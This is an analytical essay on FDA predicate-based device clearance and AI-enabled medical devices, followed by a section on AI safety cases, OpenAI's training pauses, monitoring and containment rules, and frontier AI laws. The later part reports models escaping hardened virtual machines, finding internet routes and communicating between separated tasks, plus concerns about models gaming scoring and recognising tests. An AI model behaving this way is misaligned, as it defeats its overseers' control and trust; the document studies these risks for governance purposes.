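Class II medical devices usually reach the US market by comparison with an existing product. A company has little to prove if its device is nearly the same, but may have to show from scratch that the device is safe and works if it changes a lot. This gives companies a reason to make small changes and modest claims. Nearly all AI-enabled devices have come through this route, and they typically do a narrow job, but it is hard to tell how much of that narrowness is due to the rule.

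### How does the FDA compare a new device with an old one?

The process is called 510(k) clearance, after a section of US food and drug law. The FDA's guidance, *The 510(k) Program* (2014), breaks the decision into a series of questions.

The company first picks a predicate device to compare its own with. This can be a device sold before May 1976, when the modern device law took effect, or one that the FDA has since cleared by the same kind of comparison. The company can use a predicate that its manufacturer withdrew voluntarily, but not one that the FDA removed from the market.

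The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, which the FDA judges from the proposed labelling. If its technology differs significantly from the predicate's, the FDA asks whether the difference raises a "different question" of safety or effectiveness, meaning a significant concern that didn't apply to the predicate. If so, the comparison fails, however well the device performs in tests. Otherwise the company has to show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. By law, the FDA can ask only for the minimum information it needs to decide this.

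In one of the FDA's examples, a company replaces a mechanical embryo-dissection tool with a laser. The laser could damage the embryo with heat, which nobody had to consider for the mechanical tool, so the FDA would reject the comparison.

An infusion pump with a new motor would probably pass a comparison with older pumps, because the main question is still whether it delivers the right dose. A pump that adjusts each dose to the patient's breathing might not pass, because its safety also depends on a breathing sensor. If the sensor slips off a sleeping patient, the pump could miscalculate how much morphine is safe.

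A device that fails the comparison automatically goes into Class III and normally needs premarket approval. If the risk is low enough, the company can instead request De Novo classification and show directly that the device is safe and effective. Other companies can then use that device as their predicate, so the first company pays for evidence that helps its competitors.

### Does the rule reward resemblance?

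The more a new device differs from its predicate in ways that affect safety, the more evidence the FDA asks for. The cost of passing in the earlier payoff calculation therefore rises with these differences, then jumps if the comparison fails. Based on Rogers's survey figures, meeting the Class III requirements costs about $50 million more on average than meeting those for Class II.

Companies seem to stay close to their predicates. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a report by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, cites figures for Class II and III submissions that the FDA decided between 2005 and 2007. Only about 15% involved new technological characteristics, and the FDA found 99.5% of those substantially equivalent to their predicates.

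That pass rate might mean that the FDA will accept almost anything, or that companies mostly submit devices likely to pass. Companies can ask the FDA for advice before they submit, and those with little chance of passing have a reason to choose another route or abandon the idea. The figures also can't show how many bolder devices companies would have built under a different rule. The committee concluded that it could not tell whether the process helps or hinders innovation, because the necessary information does not exist.

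### How can small differences add up?

A device that the FDA clears can become the predicate against which the next one is compared. Suppose each device in a chain performs 2% worse than the one before, a difference too small for the tests to detect. After ten generations, the newest device performs about 18% worse than the original, even though each device tested as equivalent to the one before it.

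The earliest devices in these chains of comparison may also be a poor standard. According to the Institute of Medicine, most chains go back to devices that were on sale before 1976. Expert panels sorted these into classes by type, but nobody systematically checked whether each device was safe and effective.

The best-known example is DePuy's ASR XL hip implant, which had a metal ball moving in a metal socket. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades, back to three metal hips from before 1976. The researchers, quoted in RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), said manufacturers had stopped making all three long before 2008 because patients so often needed repeat surgery.

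The ASR XL had the same problem. In 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

The ASR XL hip implant's surface, metal joint and large ball each resembled a feature of some earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". The FDA's 2014 guidance bars split predicates, but it uses the term for the practice of taking the intended use from one device and the technology from another with a different use. A company may still combine features from several devices with the same intended use if the combination raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, so the ban might not have stopped the ASR XL.

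The FDA reports in *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* that failed metal hips had worn more than the manufacturers' laboratory tests predicted before clearance. Factors associated with high wear included larger balls and pressure concentrated on the socket's rim. The FDA has since helped develop tests with more extreme loads.

The ASR XL is weaker evidence against approving ordinary Class II devices by comparison, because metal-on-metal hips were in Class III. Congress intended Class III devices to go through premarket approval and allowed comparison as a temporary measure, but manufacturers of 19 types of Class III device were still using it in December 2012. The FDA required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016, and no such hip now has that approval.

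Surgical mesh shows a similar pattern in Class II. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) cites Zargar and Carr's finding that 97% of the meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 descend from six devices sold before 1976. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr looked for public evidence on the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each and found no clinical data for any of them. Some companies may have done tests that they never published, but doctors can't learn from those.

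### Do devices inherit problems from their predicates?

Recalls are one way to study this. The FDA numbers recalls in the opposite order from devices, so a Class I recall is the most serious kind, used when there is a real chance of serious injury or death. Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, identified 156 cleared devices with a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. They could find predicates for 127 of these, and 56 of those 127 (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall.

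That share alone doesn't show that a recalled predicate raises the risk, because some kinds of device may have many recalls anyway. Kadakia and colleagues also compared devices whose predicates had Class I recalls with devices descended from matched predicates. The first group was 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). MedTech Dive reported that a companion study found a higher recall risk among devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls.

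A new device might have the same problems as its predicate because it inherited a design flaw, because the same company made both in a badly run factory, or because both have a use that is dangerous however well they are designed. Matching reduces differences in manufacturing and use but doesn't remove them all. The association between problems in predicates and in new devices is strong enough to justify asking a company how it has fixed its predicate's fault, even if approval by comparison didn't cause that fault.

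A study that counts only Class I recalls, the most serious kind, would also miss some serious harm. It would leave out the most famous failure of the process, the ASR XL, because the FDA put that recall in Class II, the middle category, according to its *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011).

### Why not require a trial for every device?

The Institute of Medicine committee wanted to replace the 510(k) process. It concluded that, with some exceptions, the process isn't intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and that it can't be made to do so while the standard is similarity to any previously cleared device. The committee also said it saw no public-health crisis from unsafe devices, and that years of clinical use give at least some confidence in older devices.

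The device industry's main lobbying group rejected the report immediately. Its president, Stephen Ubl, objected to replacing the existing system with an "untried, unproven and unspecified" one, as Pharmaceutical Processing World reported. The committee did leave the details of the replacement open, because it thought the FDA first needed to collect better information on how devices perform. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defends comparison as the right approach for most devices.

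Most cleared devices have never been recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) covers every device that the FDA cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017, with follow-up until the end of 2019.

| Route | Devices | Recalled at least once | With a Class I recall | Estimated chance of any recall within nine years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 28,246 | 10.7% | 0.8% | 12.6% |
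| Premarket approval | 310 | 27.1% | 5.2% | 32.0% |

The devices with premarket approval had more recalls even though they had faced the stricter requirement. The FDA reserves premarket approval for riskier products and often requires companies to keep studying them after approval, which makes faults easier to find, so the additional recalls don't mean that clinical trials make devices more dangerous. Dhawan and colleagues found a similar overall recall rate of 11% in more recent data, which covered devices cleared between 2008 and 2023.

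Recall rates are only a rough guide to safety. Companies have recalled products for a missing warning symbol or a hole in the packaging, and a device that works poorly may stay on sale because nobody is tracking its results.

A better defence of comparison is that trials are bad at detecting small differences. Suppose a company changes the coating on a hip implant, and 3% of patients with the old version need repeat surgery within five years. By a standard calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4% would need to follow about 5,300 patients in each group for five years. Few companies could afford that for a new coating. Laboratory tests would be much cheaper and might show more about why a coating fails.

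The same calculation weakens the case for clearing the ASR XL without a trial, because a trial would need only about 110 patients in each group to detect a rise from 3% to 13%. The problem was already visible in Australia's registry after nine months, and Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a trial might have revealed it. Approval by comparison is therefore most dangerous when a device that looks like a small change turns out to be much worse. It saves the most money when a trial would reveal the least.

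### How much evidence supports AI-enabled devices?

The FDA had authorised about 1,600 AI-enabled devices by September 2026 (Mesko, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). More are for radiology than for any other specialty. Typical products mark a possible tumour on a scan, measure the heart, or alert a specialist to a suspected stroke. Nearly all came through 510(k) clearance, which doesn't require companies to test the device prospectively on people (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025).

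Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI-enabled device authorised up to 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or a return to hospital.

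The other devices may still have been tested. Companies usually measure how accurately their software reads stored scans, and the FDA may see results that never appear in a journal or trial registry. For software that measures the size of a heart, accuracy may be enough. But software that flags possible tumours could find more of them and still leave patients no better off, if many of those tumours would never have caused harm.

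Lunde lists reliance on predicates among several barriers to better studies, along with poor financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials across many hospitals. Approval by comparison gives companies little reason to run an outcome trial. If the predicate reached the market by showing accuracy on stored scans, a competitor can usually do the same, and a company that pays for a trial may help its rivals sell similar products.

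Existing recall data provide little evidence about whether this has caused harm. Dubin and colleagues found that radiology was the only specialty with a significantly higher recall risk than orthopaedics. 16% of radiology devices were recalled, but only six of the 3,565 cleared had a Class I recall. Most of these devices were not AI, and software makers can recall a product for a fault that they fix with an update.

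### Does comparison keep medical AI narrow?

Requiring comparison with an older device makes narrow products easier to clear. A program that looks for one condition on one kind of scan has an obvious predicate (the older device it is compared with) and an obvious test, unlike a program that looks for anything wrong anywhere in the body.

A company can still build a broad product out of narrow claims. Under the FDA's guidance, a monitor that measures several vital signs can pass if each measurement has its own predicate and none interferes with the others. By the same logic, a company could extend its scan-reading software to new medical conditions one at a time. This approach favours a bundle of separately tested functions over one system that can handle a condition nobody listed.

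The technology may explain more of the pattern than the rule does. For most of the past decade, developers could build accurate medical AI only by training a network on thousands of labelled examples of a particular task, so they would probably have made narrow products under almost any rule. A better test of the rule's effect is what companies build now that general models can handle many tasks. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) includes chest X-ray software based on a foundation model, meaning a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. Companies can therefore use general technology in a product for a familiar kind of scan.

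### Do developers choose modest claims to avoid stricter evidence?

A company with a neural network that recognises bleeding in brain scans could say that it diagnoses bleeding by itself, that it helps a radiologist find bleeding, or that it moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue, which is called triage. The software could be identical in all three products.

The evidence needed would depend heavily on what the company claims its software does. For triage software, the company can usually rely on accuracy and speed on stored scans. To claim that the software helps radiologists find bleeding, the company would typically need a study in which radiologists read scans with and without it. Software that diagnoses by itself would need even stronger evidence.

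This difference makes sense because a radiologist still reads a scan if triage software misses a bleed, whereas perhaps nobody checks it if diagnostic software does. But the distinction depends on how people use the product. A busy radiologist may start to treat unflagged scans as normal, and would then be using the triage product for diagnosis with only the evidence required for triage.

In an example from the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer of a surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue wanted to claim that it treats atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The FDA treated this as a new intended use that needed premarket approval, including a study of whether patients got better. The company could have avoided that study by keeping its original, vaguer claim, even if surgeons were already using the device on patients with that condition.

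Doctors sometimes use a device for purposes very different from those its maker claimed. According to Dhawan and colleagues, surgeons widely use a type of tissue graft in breast reconstruction, although the FDA found in 2019 that it had never cleared these grafts for breast surgery. The FDA can require a warning or limitation on the label if it expects a harmful use that the company hasn't mentioned, but it can't anticipate every use.

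None of this shows why a particular AI company chose triage. Hospitals may prefer software that leaves the decision to a doctor, developers may not trust their systems to work alone, and a company may worry about lawsuits if its software makes the diagnosis. Any of these reasons would produce the same pattern as avoiding a more burdensome review. The Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the difference in burden encourages companies to prefer 510(k) clearance, but its conclusion was about the choice of route in general.

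Evidence of motive would have to come from inside companies or from how they respond to a change in the rules. In Boeing's case, investigators had company records about how employees planned to describe MCAS. For medical AI, the equivalent might be an email in which managers drop a diagnostic claim to avoid a reader study. Researchers could also check whether companies moved from triage to diagnostic claims after the FDA made diagnostic claims cheaper to support.

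Some software can avoid device regulation. Under a 2016 law, software that gives recommendations to doctors isn't a medical device if it meets several conditions. Among them, it must not analyse medical images, and doctors must be able to review the basis for each recommendation themselves. The exemption gives developers a reason to build software that explains its advice, which could make the design more verifiable but perhaps less accurate.

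### What if the software keeps changing?

A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new 510(k) submission. This suits a hip implant better than AI software, which developers may want to retrain several times a year. If every improvement requires another review, a company may leave a known weakness unfixed.

In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with its device, and if the FDA accepts it, the company can later make the listed changes without a new submission. In its final guidance on AI devices, issued in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how the company will deliver the update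 to users.

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from two brands of machine, and wants to add a third brand later. Its plan might require the following (all figures are invented):

- The company collects 2,000 X-rays from the new brand, including 400 that show a collapsed lung, and keeps them out of the training data.
- Three radiologists label the X-rays without seeing the software's answers.
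- The retrained software must flag at least 92% of the collapsed lungs and no more than 8% of the other X-rays.
- It must do at least as well as the original version on the first two brands.

If the new version passes, the company can release it, record the results and tell hospitals what has changed. If it fails, the old version stays in use. The company couldn't use this plan to start flagging pneumonia, because that would be a new claim with no agreed test.

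This is assurance-first development on a small scale, because the company and the FDA agree on the evidence before the update exists. The agreement makes expected improvements easier to release but doesn't help with unexpected ones. It therefore probably encourages developers to make changes they can describe in advance, such as supporting another machine, rather than try a new kind of model.

The plan also has the company run its own test. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires fresh X-rays for each one.

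Repeated updates could cause the same gradual decline as a chain of predicates. Comparing every update with the original version, as in the example, prevents this. Congress applied a similar idea to competitors, who can use as a predicate only the version that the FDA originally reviewed, not a version the company later changed under its plan.

### Where does this leave generative AI?

Generative AI fits the comparison process poorly. Suppose a company wants to sell a model that writes a full report on a chest X-ray, and chooses as its predicate software that flags collapsed lungs. The older product can miss a collapsed lung or raise a false alarm. The new one can also invent a finding, leave out an important one, or describe the right problem on the wrong side of the body. The FDA could reasonably decide that these errors raise different questions about safety and effectiveness, and reject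 the comparison.

The FDA has not settled how to evaluate generative AI devices. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for public comments on how to assess their risks, what evidence to require before sale and how to monitor them afterwards. The FDA said these devices may introduce risks that other AI-enabled devices do not. The paper imposes no requirements, so a developer who starts work now can't be sure what evidence the FDA will eventually want.

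The uncertainty could itself favour narrow products. A company with a general model can avoid some of the delay that Stern found for pioneering devices by selling the model as a tool for one familiar task. If the FDA authorises a generative device through De Novo classification, other companies could use it as a predicate, and the evidence for it could set the standard for later devices.

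## What do AI safety case proposals ask developers to show, and when?

Under the first detailed proposals for AI safety cases, from 2024, developers would mainly have to show that a finished system was safe enough to release. By September 2026, OpenAI was drawing up rules that would require its teams to produce safety evidence before starting or continuing major training runs. Producing evidence earlier gives developers more room to change the system. But company rules and laws still provide little guidance on how much risk is acceptable.

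### Four ways to argue that an AI system is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer could argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, defined as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. The developer first defines the system and its setting, then lists the outcomes to prevent and how each part of the system could contribute to them. The developer can then use four kinds of argument.

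An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, developers accept that the system might be able to cause one if left alone, but rely on measures around it, such as monitoring or restricted access. A trustworthiness argument is that the system wouldn't cause a catastrophe even if it could, because it behaves as its developers intend. In a deference argument, developers rely on the judgement of other AI systems that they have good reason to trust.

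Each argument favours a different design. A developer who plans to argue inability has a reason to keep the model weak, at least in dangerous subjects. Control arguments favour safeguards like those in aviation, which let the AI be complex. A trustworthiness argument would allow the most capable models, but it requires strong evidence about how a model will behave in untested situations. A developer who defers to an AI adviser instead needs evidence that the adviser is trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely less on inability as their systems become more capable.

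The other early proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Buhl and colleagues think developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and they count design, training and fine-tuning as development. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment, though they say developers could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training.

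### From a claim about hacking to a test result

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, helped turn the inability argument into a template. The top-level claim in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is that a model doesn't have hacking abilities that pose an unacceptable risk. To support this claim, the developer identifies ways the model could lead to harm, chooses tasks that represent them, decides how to test the model on those tasks, and explains how the results support the claim.

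For example, a criminal with little technical training might use the model to break into a hospital's network. The developer can't try this on a real hospital, so it builds a mock network of ten computers and asks the model to steal a file from the last one. The developer has to decide which hacking tools the model can use, how many attempts it gets and whether a human expert may help. Suppose the model fails all 100 attempts.

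That result supports the top claim only if the model would probably also fail with better tools and prompts, and if a model that can't break into the mock network is unlikely to help a criminal break into a real one. The developer also needs reason to think that its list of possible harms leaves out nothing serious.

A hundred failures may be less reassuring than they sound. If attempts are independent, a model with a 3% chance of success on each one would have about a 5% chance of failing all 100. A criminal who then made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

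Making the test harder can also weaken the evidence. Engineers usually gain confidence when a product passes a demanding test, but an inability argument depends on the model failing. If the mock network has better defences than most hospitals, a dangerous model would probably fail too, so by Bloomfield and Rushby's measure the result would be almost no evidence of inability.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise the template because it supports one of its claims, that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with evidence but no argument linking the evidence to the claim. To make that argument, developers might have to explain why the mock network is a fair substitute for a real one, which would give a reviewer a chance to disagree.

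AISI made safety cases one of its research programmes in 2024. Researchers there and elsewhere have since sketched cases for control measures, for safeguards against misuse, and for models that might secretly pursue their own aims. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that such cases could help companies meet the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises from 2024. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

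### Is release too late to ask for evidence?

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases, most of which focus on release, don't follow the established practice they are named after. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start work on the system and maintain the case until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence for its safety.

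Feakins and colleagues give examples of decisions that an earlier safety case could influence. A developer worried that a model might help someone make biological weapons could change its training data. Before building a new kind of model, managers could also consider whether it would be more capable but harder to monitor. If the safety case starts at release, the developer has already made these choices, and changing them could mean retraining the model.

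One AI safety case proposal includes an example whose top goal is that the model doesn't lead to a catastrophe. The example divides the controls for each hazard into those applied during development, at deployment and after deployment, which gives developers a place to record a change in the training data. But it is an illustration rather than a trial, so it doesn't show that a developer who used it would build a different model.

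*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a safety case should balance safety against concerns such as privacy and fairness, integrate the technical and social parts of the argument, and be grounded in established safety practice ("BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded). The case covers the whole system in its setting, whether the AI is a narrow tool or a general-purpose model. This makes it broader than the AISI template, but it also takes more work and gives reviewers more places to disagree about what counts as acceptable.

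Established safety methods may not transfer easily to advanced AI. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, agrees that assurance should begin with development. Engineers normally start by separating the system from its environment and specifying the conditions in which people will use it. Long argues that doing this for a highly capable AI system soon raises unsolved scientific questions. For example, the designers of a general-purpose AI agent would struggle to list the places where people will use it, as the designers of an infusion pump can.

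Setting a threshold is also difficult. British safety regulators often expect a company to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem infinite, and suggest that this principle eases the problem. It is hard to see how, because no cost is out of proportion to preventing an infinite harm. A company would still have to choose what probability of catastrophe to accept.

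### Does writing a safety case harm judgement?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) explains that a risk report collects the evidence about how much catastrophic risk a company is creating now and will create soon. Unlike a safety case, which has to conclude that the system is safe, a risk report can conclude that the risk is high. Greenblatt worries that researchers who spend months arguing that a system is safe will come to believe it too easily. Anthropic has since published risk reports, and the evaluation group METR reviewed one of them in October 2026.

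Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case also involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. They see Greenblatt's complaint as an old one about safety cases that merely confirm what a company has already decided. Their reply answers the charge that companies should collect evidence instead of writing arguments, but it doesn't remove the bias, because a team can gather evidence for years and still interpret it in whatever way lets the project continue.

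The Nimrod safety case, which many of those involved treated as paperwork, supports Greenblatt's concern. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside each safety case, so that they see the best arguments on both sides. Feakins and colleagues respond that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. That rejection is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that risk cases would fail at an AI company.

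Writing a safety case may also improve a researcher's thinking. One contributor quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* suggests protecting against hidden misalignment by using a varied group of AI models that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way, and says they wouldn't have been thinking about this without considering how to make a comprehensive safety case. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how assurance-first development is supposed to work: a researcher finds a gap in the safety argument and thinks of a different design.

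There is another reason to start a safety case early. Looking for gaps at the beginning of a project may lead researchers to better designs, but looking for them close to release may encourage researchers to explain them away.

### OpenAI asks for evidence before training continues

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training to gather more safety evidence. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A company with such a model can no longer use AISI's inability template for it and needs to argue from control or trustworthiness.

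OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs and tests to check its safeguards and look for evidence that the models behaved as intended. The company said the new security standards had caused great cost and delay. It didn't say what evidence would be enough to restart the largest run.

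OpenAI also introduced new monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. This added expense is part of the cost of passing in the earlier payoff calculation, and would give a developer a reason to prefer models that are cheaper to monitor.

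On 28 September, the company went further in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documents should cover three areas:

- For alignment training, the team checks its data and scoring for flaws that could teach a model to cheat. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
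- For containment, the team secures both the sandbox where a model runs and the infrastructure around it, and keeps attacking them to find weaknesses.
- For monitoring, the team must be able to catch known kinds of bad behaviour and respond to serious alerts within a set time.

Another team member then looks for flaws in the case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including research heads, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to activate a plan for pausing all affected training.

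The dissenting report addresses Greenblatt's concern by making somebody responsible for arguing that the model may be unsafe. Individual vetoes could help too. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting an unsafe run, they would stop 87.5% of unsafe runs. But their judgements probably wouldn't be independent, since they work for the same company and read the same case.

Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. This rule is stronger than the August one, which relied on staff to decide to pause. But if acknowledging the alert is enough to keep training going, a busy employee could acknowledge it without investigating properly.

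A senior leader responsible for a training run must answer for its safety case and for any incident, and this counts towards their performance review. That gives them a reason to take the evidence seriously, but also to play down an incident. OpenAI's guidelines partly guard against this by requiring records of the model's actions that nobody can alter, and by giving auditors enough access to check the safety case.

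All of this depends on employees being willing to object. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's handling of the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it fired the researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Whichever account is right, an employee who fears dismissal is likely to write a milder dissenting report.

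### What has changed, and what is still an aspiration?

The clearest changes are to OpenAI's training environment. In October, the company announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. The announcement followed what Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, describes as a series of incidents. Engineers built offline environments for the models to use instead.

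OpenAI then had its strongest models attack these defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) lists three kinds of weakness that the models found: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks meant to be separate. The company presents its stronger defences as the basis for resuming frontier training. Looking for evidence seems to have exposed faults in time to fix them. A new model might still find a route that the older ones missed, so failing to find weaknesses would be strong evidence only about models no more capable than the attackers.

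By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safeguards for research, internal use and public release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the training run stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. When the stop isn't automatic, the human decision is likely to take longer than the stop itself, as the August rules allowed 30 minutes for it.

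OpenAI calls the full safety case an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that is hard to foresee. When OpenAI published the September guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them.

The guidelines also specify who decides more clearly than what level of risk is acceptable. Because any one reviewer can veto, the threshold in practice is whatever the most cautious reviewer will accept, and a team with a deadline knows exactly whom it has to convince.

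These changes mostly made the model's surroundings safer and easier to check. There is less evidence that they changed the model itself. OpenAI did say in August that it was applying its main alignment methods at more stages of training and improving how it detects and discourages unsafe behaviour, but it didn't report how much difference this made.

### How much would the law settle in advance?

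In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training before it starts. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The outline is clearest about who decides, since a government could overrule the developer. The 90-day waiting period would allow time to collect evidence, but waiting alone doesn't make a model safer. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that large companies may support rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Rogers's findings on medical devices make this plausible, because heavier requirements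 held back inexperienced companies most.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The delay could still be valuable if Anthropic uses it to find a fault that would be harder to fix later.

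California already has a frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must publish a summary of their assessments by the time they release a new model. The law defines catastrophic risk, but each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. California can fine a company that breaks its published promises, which could encourage cautious companies to promise less.

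The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which requires them to assess four risks in particular: weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, loss of control, hacking, and harmful manipulation. Companies should assess a model throughout its life, but their main report to the European Commission is due around the time the model goes on sale.

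The code specifies more of the method than California does. It calls for up-to-date tests, serious attempts to bring out a model's full abilities and, in many cases, independent evaluators. Companies still define their own levels of acceptable risk and decide whether a model meets them, but the Commission can disagree. Since August 2026, it has had the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

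| Source of requirement | When evidence is due | Claim | Method | Threshold | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber template | Before release | Fixed: no unacceptable cyber risk | Partly fixed: test tasks based on possible harms | Left to the developer | Left open |
| OpenAI's September guidelines | Before a frontier reinforcement-learning run starts or continues | Partly fixed: three areas to cover | Partly fixed | Left to the reviewers | Fixed: senior OpenAI leaders |
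| Amodei's plan | Before risky training | Broad: risks from frontier AI | Partly fixed: risk assessments and outside tests | A waiting period, not a level of risk | Fixed: government can block training |
| California's law | By release | Partly fixed: the law defines catastrophic risk | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | The developer, with fines for broken promises |
| EU code | Throughout, with a report around release | Partly fixed: four named risks | Partly fixed | Left to the developer | The developer, but the Commission can intervene |

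OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets Californian and EU rules. Its risk assessments cover released models and some models used only inside the company that might evade oversight. The company's voluntary guidelines therefore ask for evidence earlier than its main legal document does, but OpenAI can change them more easily.

Developers may also be able to avoid the compute thresholds in both laws by finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, even though those models would be no safer. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but California's definition depends on the number of calculations.

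Stricter evidence requirements may need agreement between companies, because a company that waits for evidence can lose customers to a rival that doesn't. OpenAI has therefore proposed shared limits that developers could exceed only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The first check would assess monitorability, or how well people can detect or predict what a model does from its reasoning and actions. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how to pass the check (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

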